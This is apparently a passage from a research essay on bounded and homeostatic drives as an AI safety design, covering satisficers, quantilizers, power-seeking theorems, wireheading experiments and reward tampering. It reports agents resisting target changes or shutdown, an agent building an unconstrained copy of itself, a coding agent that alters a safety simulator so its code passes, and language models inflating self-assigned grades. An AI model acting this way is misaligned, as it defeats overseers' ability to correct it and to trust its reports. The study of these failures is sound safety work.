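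An agent with a bounded drive may also have a reason to resist or influence changes to its target. Pihlakas's agents have little use for long-term plans because they assume that their targets may change, but an agent can have a setpoint without making that assumption. Suppose an agent has a target of 100 and judges the future by that target. It then expects a change to 150 to bring a loss of 2,500, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If it instead judges the future by whatever target is in force at the time, it has a reason to influence which target the user chooses. With 120 paperclips in the bin, persuading the user to set the target to 120 would reduce its drive from 400 to zero. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist such changes nor to bring them about, and says that the details still need to be worked out.

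Pihlakas would also include objectives such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, which would work as a partial off switch. Any agent could have these objectives, but they are harder to outweigh when the task is bounded. This may be how boundedness helps most with interruption.

### Recounting a hundred paperclips

A standard objection to bounded goals is that an agent can always become more certain of having reached them. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a bin contains exactly 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has counted them and is 99 per cent sure there are 100. Each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, but the effort subtracts 0.001 from the agent's score.

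| Recount | Confidence | Gain | Gain minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% to 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Second | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| Third | 99.99% to 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

If effort carried no penalty, the agent would always have a reason to count again, even though all the recounts together could add no more than 0.01. With the penalty, it recounts once and stops. Each tenfold increase in the value of a correct bin adds only one recount, so the agent would recount four times if a correct bin were worth 1,000 instead of 1.

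So a bounded goal with a modest penalty for effort stops the obsessive counting. But it has to be the right penalty. Sealing off the building might take the agent no more effort than a recount, whatever it does to the people inside, so a penalty for effort would not deter it. The result also depends on the all-or-nothing score. With a squared drive, a 1 per cent chance that one paperclip is missing adds only 0.01 to the expected drive, but a 1 per cent chance that somebody has emptied the bin adds 100. The agent would then put great effort into checking.

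### A lazy agent with a tireless helper

In a comment on Pihlakas's post, Steven Byrnes raised what he called the standard concern about mild optimisers, that they tend to turn themselves into strong optimisers or build them. His example is an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It would not build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty, but it could rent a server, copy its own code, delete the part that makes it lazy, and leave the copy to work on the problem without rest. Byrnes compares this to a person with debts who takes Adderall to concentrate at work. Giving the AI other objectives doesn't help, he argues, because it can pursue them while the copy builds the fortress.

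Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but said homeostasis is one of several necessary properties and was never meant to be sufficient. Pihlakas also argued that the helper would have drawbacks for the original agent, which would be accountable for whatever the helper did and should care about the side effects on its other objectives. A properly built helper would also understand diminishing returns and eventually stop adding to the walls. Pihlakas added that the count doesn't need to stay at 100 forever, because whoever ordered the paperclips will presumably collect them.

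In the recounting example, an agent working alone recounts once and ends with a score of 0.998. If it builds a copy that recounts without limit, and the copy's effort isn't penalised, the agent's score approaches 1 minus the penalty for setting up the copy. Building the copy is worthwhile if that penalty is below 0.002, so Byrnes's objection requires the setup penalty to be small but not zero. If the designer also penalises the agent for the copy's effort, the advantage disappears, but the designer then has to define which work in the world counts as done on the agent's behalf.

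Byrnes is more convincing on the main point. Legal accountability affects the agent's choice only if it enters one of the drives. People would want the agent to build a helper that understands diminishing returns, but a different helper may serve the agent's score better. Pihlakas's argument about side effects is stronger, but it covers only side effects on things the agent has a drive for.

Boundedness offers some protection that Byrnes's example leaves out. With a squared drive, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the helper leaves 1,000 extra paperclips in the bin adds 100 to the expected drive, so the agent should avoid helpers it cannot trust. This protection weakens as the agent gets better at building reliable helpers. Another commenter on the post liked homeostatic design for agents of roughly human ability that cannot copy themselves in large numbers, and this seems about right.

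### Satisficers and quantilizers

Other designs leave the goal alone and limit how hard the agent pursues it. A *satisficer*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well by the same measure, and rewriting itself may be simpler for the agent than working out a detailed plan.

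A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so its expected total is 9. To meet her threshold, Sally has to turn herself into a maximiser before the toss.

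In most situations, though, the argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser, since staying as it is could also be good enough. The argument is also weaker against a setpoint. Another commenter proposed an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would choose not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range. Armstrong answered that the agent already is a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. Both are right, because a homeostatic agent doesn't try to maximise paperclips but may maximise its closeness to the target, which raises the problems of the recounting and the helper again.

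*Quantilization* is a proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem that quantilization addresses with an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans people would normally use, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most 1 per cent of the time, even if those plans score highest and a maximiser would therefore always choose one.

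That guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it covers only a single choice. If each choice carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash, a crash may well have happened after a hundred choices.

We can compare the designs using the paperclip bin. The agent can stop after the first count, when it is 99 per cent sure, or it can recount (99.9 per cent), seal off the building (99.99 per cent) or keep making paperclips. The effort penalty is 0.001 for recounting and 0.01 for sealing the building. Of the people who normally do this job, 90 per cent stop, 9.9 per cent recount and 0.1 per cent seal the building.

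| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Keeps making them |
| Maximise the chance of exactly 100, effort free | Seals the building |
| The same, minus the cost of effort | Recounts |
| Satisfice: pick at random among plans at least 95 per cent sure | Stops, recounts or seals the building, with equal probability |
| Quantilize: pick from the top tenth of what people do, effort free | Recounts 99 per cent of the time, seals the building 1 per cent |

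The setpoint is enough to stop the overproduction, but preventing the agent from sealing the building requires either a suitable penalty or a restriction to normal behaviour. A designer can use a setpoint and quantilization together.

### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Many researchers expect capable agents to seek power and avoid shutdown whatever their goals, because both help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a state's power as the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted for the state's own reward. Their theorems assume a finite, fully observable world, rewards that depend on the state, and an optimal policy. The world must also have a certain symmetry, in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps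 more.

They then prove that the choice with more options is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means most of the ways to shuffle one reward function's values among the states. Suppose Pac-Man can end up eaten by a ghost, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome requires him to stay alive. For agents that maximise their average reward per step, the same kind of counting implies that most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

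Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. Their result covers satisficers, as well as quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every outcome the same weight. It doesn't cover quantilizers whose base distribution comes from human behaviour, the feature that is supposed to make them safe.

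In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5. If death is worth 0, it always survives, and otherwise it survives half the time. Averaged over the six orders, it survives two-thirds of the time, as do the optimiser and an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random. Satisficing therefore does not remove the tendency to survive, but the theorem's result here comes from counting outcomes and is little guide to how strongly any one agent is drawn to power.

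A setpoint objective fits the theorems' assumptions if the regulated variable is part of the state, because the negative of the drive is then a reward on states. The theorems' conclusions hold for most shufflings of that reward among states, but most of those shufflings are not setpoint rewards, since they scatter the top scores among unrelated states. The objective a designer writes may therefore be an exception. Turner and Tadepalli give one such exception, a reward of 1 for the starting state and 0 everywhere else, for which any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than pick them at random.

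Varying only the setpoint is more informative. Suppose a bin contains 40 paperclips when somebody is about to switch the agent off, and the agent's target could be any whole number from 0 to 100. Only a target of 40 has been met, so shutdown would come too early for an agent with any of the other 100 targets. Before an agent reaches its target, the counting argument therefore applies to setpoints much as it does to other goals. Once the target is reached, the argument has little force unless something might disturb the bin.

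The result on avoiding shutdown is relevant to agents penalised for the level of their drive. If an agent is instead rewarded for reducing its drive, and the deviation is bounded, the reward averages zero over an endless run whatever the agent does, because the rises and falls cancel. An agent that maximised this average would be indifferent between shutdown and everything else.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad questions how much such theorems add to the case that AI may soon pose an existential risk. Avoiding a terminal state in Pac-Man is very different from taking power over people, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others.

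### Could a bounded proxy still cause a catastrophe?

More recent theory asks what happens when a very capable agent pursues a goal that differs from what its designers want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider goals that are fixed in advance and depend only on outcomes. The designers' real preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy with full knowledge of its environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy must contain at least this much information about the real preferences:

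information ≥ K / p

Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the easiest single outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. K grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the agent can rarely achieve exactly the outcome it aims for, the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

How demanding this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the designers' real preferences assign a safe result a value of at least 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million. K is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is feasible. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues imagine millions or billions of outcomes, each of which could take terabytes to specify. Their basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another.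 A second version allows groups of similar outcomes, but the researchers argue that this would not help much in practice.

Their argument also applies to goals with a finite best score, because every proxy in their model has a top-ranked outcome. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs a power grid and has to keep outages down and pass periodic safety simulations. The goal is bounded because there can't be fewer than zero outages. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

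The model also doesn't let an agent rest at its setpoint. A few setpoints leave an enormous number of outcomes tied for first place, and the model breaks ties by an arbitrary fixed order that doesn't favour doing nothing. The theorem doesn't cover a penalty on the agent's own actions, because such a penalty doesn't depend on the outcome alone. The penalty on effort that stopped the recounting may therefore matter more for safety than the bound on the number of paperclips.

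Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from a set of harmless default policies, and vary its optimisation pressure against that penalty. For any amount of information the designers can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure does better than the defaults. Like quantilization, the penalty limits how far the agent departs from normal behaviour. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right level of pressure.

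*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and calls for a firm limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It also argues that training never produces exactly the agent that the objective describes, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. The simulated quadruped that overate on the wrong diet is a small example, and it shows that a bound in the reward formula does not guarantee bounded behaviour.

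Maier and colleagues conclude that continued optimisation is liable to end in loss of control, which is harder to accept on this evidence. A trained controller that keeps a room a tenth of a degree too warm also fails to satisfy its objective exactly, but it does no harm. They would answer that developers have no mathematical way to tell harmless errors from those that grow under continued optimisation. Testing can usually distinguish them in a controller that regulates one temperature, but it cannot cover every situation a general-purpose agent might meet.

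## How agents game their own drives

A bound limits how much reward an agent can get from a drive, but the agent may still collect that reward without doing what its designer wanted. *Drive hacking* means relieving a drive without achieving the condition the drive was meant to secure. The sweeping robot could do this in four ways.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | The agent repeats a rewarded event in the world | The robot keeps leaving the dock and coming back, because each docking brings a reward |
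| Signal tampering | The agent changes the reading that its reward is computed from | The robot resets its battery gauge to 70 per cent |
| Misjudged outcome | The agent overestimates what an event does for a need | A broken dock adds no charge, but the robot credits it with two units per visit |
| Moving setpoint | The target drifts away from the level the designer chose | The target charge sinks to whatever the robot usually has |

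Farming and signal tampering are familiar problems in AI safety. The best-studied cases of misjudged outcomes and moving setpoints come from research on overeating and addiction in animals.

### Food that tastes better than it is

Reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model depends on the effect an animal expects a mouthful to have, while its internal state changes by the actual effect. They cite a 1969 experiment by McFarland that separated the two. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. When that key stopped working, a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or straight into the stomach. Only the animals that received water by mouth, and so could taste it, learned to use the yellow key. But when animals received part of their water each way, they stopped after the same total amount whatever the mixture, so stopping depended on how much water reached the body.

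Nothing stops an agent built this way from repeating an action that seems useful but does nothing. Suppose the sweeping robot is 3 units below its target charge and visits the broken dock. It expects its drive to fall from 9 to 1, so it receives a reward of 8. Its charge doesn't change, so the next visit brings another 8. An agent that keeps checking its estimates against its real charge will eventually lose interest, as the simulated rats did with lithium.

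Overeating is a different problem, because rich food does feed the animal. Keramati and Gutkin model it by adding a bonus for taste, T, which does not depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Take a squared drive with one variable, and write x for the current level minus the setpoint. A meal with content K then gives a reward of

r = x² − (x + K)² + T = −2xK − K² + T

Now remove the bonus and raise the setpoint by an amount s instead. The same meal gives

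r = (x − s)² − (x + K − s)² = −2xK − K² + 2sK

The two rewards are equal when 2sK = T, so

s = T/(2K)

The taste bonus therefore changes every meal's reward as much as raising the setpoint by T/(2K) would. Keramati and Gutkin show that underestimating the current level by T/(2K) also has the same effect, so the animal behaves as if it were hungrier than it is. Someone who only watches the animal eat cannot tell these explanations apart.

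If the robot gets a bonus of 4 each time it takes on one unit of charge, its setpoint in effect rises by 2 units, from 70 to 90 per cent. If it takes on two units each time for the same bonus, the setpoint rises by only 1 unit. The effect is worst for food with a lot of taste and little content. Simulated agents preferred tasty food to plain food with the same content.

The bonus also removes the upper limit on the drive's total reward, because the agent keeps the bonus when its level falls again. Suppose the robot is at its setpoint and deliberately drains one unit of charge. It loses 1, then gets 1 + 4 for recharging, so at γ = 0.9 the cycle has a net value of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. A designer might add a small docking bonus to speed up training, and that is enough to make the robot drain and recharge its battery repeatedly to collect it.

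### A setpoint that climbs

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the animal expected. Redish's *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) models this as an addition to the prediction error that learning cannot cancel out. When an agent learns about food, it stops raising its estimate once the estimate matches the reward. But if a drug keeps the error at 1 or more and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising by at least 0.1 with every dose. This is signal tampering that affects the error the agent learns from rather than the reward.

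An error that never reaches zero would also prevent blocking, because an animal would keep learning about any new cue that came with the drug. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward baseline that rises with long exposure, and predicts that blocking does occur with cocaine.

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) explains addiction in terms of a homeostatic drive. In this model, cocaine quickly raises a regulated variable, probably one that depends on dopamine's effects in the nucleus accumbens. If the variable was below its setpoint, the relief from the dose is the reward. Each dose also raises the setpoint slightly. The setpoint falls back slowly during abstinence and always stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

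This accounts for the well-known finding that rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day take a steady amount, while rats with six hours take more and more, eventually reaching a rate 200 per cent higher than the first group's. In the simulation, the setpoint recovers during 23 hours without the drug but not during 18. Sessions longer than about three hours leave too little time for it to recover. A higher setpoint takes more cocaine to maintain because the body clears a roughly constant share of the drug present. If it clears a tenth in a given time, an animal needs 1 unit to stay at a level of 10, and 2 units to stay at 20.

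The model also accounts for the effects of pairing each dose with an electric shock. Both groups of rats immediately took fewer doses. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats were still taking less three sessions later. In the simulation, agents with a raised setpoint have enough need to try the lever occasionally, so they discover that the shocks have ended. A penalty may therefore stop deterring an agent once its need has grown.

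Keramati and colleagues tested two of the model's predictions. One was that a sudden cut in portion size causes a burst of responding, as the 2014 theory predicts. They cut the dose from 1 to 0.125 milligrams halfway through a session, and 21 rats took their next few doses in quicker succession than later ones, as they should if they aim for a setpoint. In older data from 17 rats, those that responded to the smallest doses also reached the highest rates, which fits the idea that rats differ in setpoint.

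A third prediction, which that paper leaves untested, should worry anyone who judges an agent by its behaviour. In the simulation, the agent learns to stop pressing the lever over ten days in which it delivers no cocaine, but the agent's setpoint remains high. Once the lever delivers cocaine again, use should return to its old peak within one six-hour session.

The model's weakest assumption is that rats have a deficit before they first take cocaine. A drug that only relieves a deficit would have no value to a rat without one, yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave rats short of stimulation, and cite experiments in which rats living in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine. That may be right, but they don't measure the deficit independently of the drug-taking it is supposed to explain. Most of the data also come from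 one co-author's laboratory, and a small minority of experiments elsewhere found no escalation. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues more broadly that such models may fit people's experience of addiction poorly.

In an artificial agent, an adaptive setpoint could also fall. Suppose the robot's setpoint moves a tenth of the way towards its current charge at every step, and the robot is 3 units short. If it does nothing, its deviation shrinks to 2.7 and its drive falls from 9 to 7.29. This earns it a reward of 1.71, which gives it a reason to wait for the setpoint to fall instead of recharging.

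### Addicted agents

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) looked for addiction in the game of Snake, in which a snake grows each time it eats a seed and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave k times the reward of a seed but lengthened the snake by u units, making the rest of the game harder.

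Behzadan and colleagues trained agents on an eight-by-eight board, 20 times for each setting. Agents scored best when the drug had no effect. Agents given a drug worth 1.5 or 6 times as much as a seed scored lower, even though the drug's reward counted towards the score. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents may simply have settled on a mediocre strategy.

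The paper's theory does not explain this experiment. Behzadan and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees addiction, and say that their strongest drug meets it. On this board, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a snake that starts four squares long, the condition requires k to be above 55, but they used 6. A second condition requires u to be larger than k, so eating one drug that met both would make the snake long enough to nearly fill the board. The experiment shows that a tempting short-term reward can hold back a learner, which is a weaker claim than saying the agents were addicted.

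*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a recent successor, built the disorder in from the start. Its agents learned from images of a simple three-dimensional world that contained a drug source. At three strengths of an "addiction" setting, the share of time they spent at the source rose from zero to 63, 78 and 74 per cent. They moved forward about as often as healthy agents did, so a monitor that tracked only general activity would not have detected the disorder. There were only five runs, and because researchers put the effect in by hand, the results are little evidence of how often it would arise by itself.

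### A button that satisfies every need

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested an agent that, unlike those, had a drive with a ceiling on its total reward. The tests used two small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, with higher rewards for finishing sooner.

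The agents also had needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need ranged from 0 (satisfied) to 1, started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. A new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up satisfied the need to grasp, and opening a door satisfied the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. Any fall in the drive added to the agent's reward, and any rise subtracted from it.

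These needs helped the agent learn. The PPO algorithm learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, and in all 20 when slowly growing needs were added. Metoyer then made one of the agent's seven actions, which otherwise did nothing, reset all three needs to zero.

The table shows how many runs out of 20 ended with an agent that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. Slow needs take 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, and fast ones take 40. *Normalisation*, a common step in PPO, rescales the agent's estimates of how good its actions were so that they have the same spread in every batch of experience.

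| Task | Needs | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Slow | On | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | Slow | Off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | Fast | On | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | Fast | Off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | Slow | On | 0 | 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it.

Solving the task gave more reward than pressing the reset alone, so the size of the reward does not explain this behavior. As shown earlier, the total reward from a drive cannot exceed its starting value, here 0.75, even if the agent presses a reset, and an agent that never solves the task gets no other reward. Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each task for routes that solve it, and on every layout the best route with a reset had a discounted return of at least 1.46. On these routes the agent presses the reset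 once or twice on the way to the goal, so the best policy includes a little tampering but still solves the task.

The trained agents chose their actions almost at random. The typical agent scored between 1.84 and 1.94 on a measure of randomness where 1.95 means choosing all seven actions equally often. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about 15 per cent, and they wandered until time ran out. Their needs stayed low throughout. When Metoyer replayed them on the 200 layouts, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from the drive, but less than half of the total reward they could have earned by solving the task.

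Metoyer calls this wireheading, which is a little strong. PPO agents whose needs grew slowly pressed the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than the 14 per cent for an agent acting at random. Those whose needs grew fast pressed it on 19 to 27 per cent. Metoyer describes it more carefully as PPO failing to learn the task and adjusting its rate of pressing to how fast the needs grow. The outcome is equally bad for a designer, because a working agent became useless once it could satisfy its own needs.

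### Why a sound incentive was not enough

A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. Metoyer's untested explanation is that these presses keep its needs low and earn it most of the drive's reward before it has learned anything, so it can learn little from the drive except when to press. Metoyer also suggests that the agent gets relief constantly but reaches the goal only rarely and by accident, so after normalisation the many small changes in the drive may outweigh the occasional success.

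Some of the training records fit this account. The typical agent first reached the goal after about 27,000 of its two million steps, so the agents did find the task reward. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before they declined. The role of normalisation remains unclear because, without it, agents with the reset still failed, but so did every agent with the task reward alone.

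A better test would allow one press per episode. The best policy would hardly change, but a random agent could no longer stay satisfied. If Metoyer is right, the task should then become learnable again.

Charging for the reset had a large effect, as these results for DoorKey with slow needs show.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Typical length of a late episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps |
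| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps |

Metoyer had expected only 3 successes at a penalty of 0.1 per press. Random pressing would explain the sharp change. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 reduces a random agent's discounted reward by about 1.4, nearly twice the most that the drive can add. A penalty of 0.01 reduces it by only about 0.14, so the agent still gains well overall by pressing at random. Even at the higher penalty, agents with the reset learned more slowly than those without one, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode.

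Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses over four rounds of experiments, and 9 of them failed. Most of the predictions carry a digital fingerprint, but the dates are Metoyer's own. One failed hypothesis, that agents learn faster when their needs grow back, bears on the case for drives in general. Agents with such needs learned no faster than agents whose needs stayed satisfied. The benefit seems to have come from the reward for first picking up the key and opening the door, which a designer could provide without any drive. The need to explore, used alone, also worked less well than an ordinary bonus for new views. Agents with that need solved DoorKey in at most 11 runs, compared with 17 for agents with the bonus.

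The experiment used two small tasks and one learning algorithm, nearly always with the same settings. The most serious gap is that Metoyer never varied the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, although the failed agents acted almost as randomly as possible. A fault in the code also hid door openings during the first episode in each copy of the environment. The calculation that solving the task earns more reward was done after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. The results are strong evidence that this learner can fail with a bounded drive, but they don't show how common such failures are.

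### Picking up the same key

Some agents without a reset repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. In DoorKey with normalisation, none of 20 agents did this when needs took 160 steps to grow, but 4 did at 60 steps, 9 at 40 and 18 at 30.

The nine farming agents that Metoyer examined, whose needs grew in 20 steps, also lost reward from their drives. They lost between 1.3 and 1.5 per episode because their needs to explore and to open stayed near their maximum. Metoyer suspected that agents learned to farm before they had ever found the goal, but starting their training in the room with the goal did not reduce farming. Ten of 20 agents still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.

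In KeyCorridor, farming was temporary. With the fastest needs, the typical agent at one point picked up the key about 28 times per episode, but every agent later solved the task.

The bound did help in one comparison. With normalisation off, no agent farmed its drive in DoorKey, while all 20 agents that received a fixed bonus for every event farmed the bonus, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. A fixed bonus gives the full reward each time, whereas a drive first penalises the agent as a need grows and then rewards it for relieving that need. When each event was rewarded only once per episode, all 20 agents also solved the task without farming. This limit suits events that only need to happen once, such as opening a door, but not recurring needs such as charging a battery every day.

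### When tampering is the best policy

Metoyer's agents tampered against their own interest, but most of the theory concerns agents for which tampering is the best policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering: changing the rule that turns information into reward, and feeding that rule false information. Rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains do the first. A self-driving car does the second if it discovers a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Metoyer's reset is also the second kind, because it changes the needs fed into the reward formula and not the formula itself.

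An agent that can grade its own work can tamper with its reward especially easily. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that tampering is always the best action if it is available in every state and earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while honest work earns at most some q < 1. An agent that always tampers gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it instead spends the first step on honest work and then does as well as possible, it gets at most q + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − q.

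Reward in this proof is bounded at each step, but the total grows with every step. An agent rewarded for drive reduction gains nothing from a second press just after resetting its needs, because it has no drive left to reduce. The proof does apply, after a change of scale, to an agent penalized at every step for the level of its drive, provided that regulation without tampering always leaves some deviation. The protection a bound gives against tampering therefore depends on whether it limits the total reward or only the reward at each step.

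Africa and Ting tested their prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. After each answer, the model gave itself a grade between 0 and 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure.

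When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. The gap between grades and quality reached 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A model can also inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got three-quarters of the answers right.

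Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation, but a gap of about 0.55 remained for summaries. Some of that gap may come from the outside measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give a good sentence a low score. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because grades can influence whether people trust and deploy it.

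### Prices, sensors and the state of the world

We can use the identity for drive reduction to calculate the penalty that would deter an agent from tampering. Suppose the robot is 3 units below its target and can charge one unit per step, so its drive, the squared distance from the target, falls from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0. At γ = 0.9, charging earns a discounted reward of 8.51. If the robot instead falsifies its gauge to show the target level, it earns the full 9 at once, a gain of 0.49, so a penalty of 0.5 for tampering would be enough to deter it. If the designer had penalised the level of the drive instead of rewarding its reduction, the gain from tampering would be 4.9, ten times as much. At γ = 0.99, the gain under the level penalty would be a hundred times the gain under drive reduction.

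So when drives are bounded, a small penalty can deter tampering, at least for an agent that plans well. The penalty must also outweigh anything else the robot gains, such as the time it saves by not visiting the dock. It has to increase if the robot's need grows, as the rats that put up with shocks suggest. The designer also has to know what to penalize, so nobody can set a penalty for exploiting a flaw in the gauge that only the robot has discovered. Metoyer could penalize the reset because it was a single, labelled action.

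Protecting the sensor avoids that problem for a while. The robot's gauge could sit in a sealed unit that the agent's software cannot write to, with a second gauge as a check. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They also point out a drawback of giving the reward its own sensor, which is that the agent can falsify that sensor's readings and still plan with accurate readings from another. If the agent plans with the same readings that determine its reward, falsifying them also removes information it needs to act, and a robot that relies on a false gauge reading will soon be stranded in a corridor.

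A designer can try to remove the agent's reason to tamper instead of blocking it. One proposal computes reward from the agent's best estimate of the world rather than from the latest sensor reading. A robot that has just reset its battery gauge can account for the reset, and it has other evidence about the charge, such as how the motor behaves under load. Its estimate of the charge, and therefore its reward, should hardly change. This works only if the reward rule interprets the agent's estimates correctly, which is difficult when they are patterns in a neural network.

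This would not have helped Metoyer's agents, because their needs were only stored numbers, so an agent that pressed the reset was right to conclude that its needs were zero. The battery gauge measures a real charge, and the reward can be based on that charge. For a need such as opening, the designer would have to base the reward on whether the door is open. The need then becomes an ordinary goal about the world, with the usual difficulty of measuring it well.

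Setpoints need a different safeguard, because an agent that judges each future by the setpoint it would have at that time might gain by changing the setpoint. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that judge every future by their current reward function, which removes that gain.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward rule may still resist other people's changes to that rule, depending on whether it considers how they would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a faulty rule that rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the rule, and the agent can also change the rule itself. A standard agent changes the rule to reward both and collects everything. An agent that uses its current rule and foresees that a new one would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting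 rocks. An agent that plans as though its current rule will always guide it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

The last design leaves the setpoint open to correction, but the agent also will not protect it from accidents such as a slow drift like the one in the cocaine model. The designer would therefore need to set firm limits on the setpoint and check it from outside the agent. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, and they leave rewards that come from inside the agent, such as those from drives, for later work.

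## Agents with something to lose: self-preservation and care for others

Metoyer's agents could reset their needs without consequence, but a robot that falsifies its battery gauge soon runs out of power. Some neuroscientists want to build machines whose needs all work like the battery, so that neglecting any of them damages the machine. They hope such machines would care about what happens to themselves and, with the right design, to others. But a machine built to protect itself may also resist people who want to turn it off.

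### Machines that can come to harm

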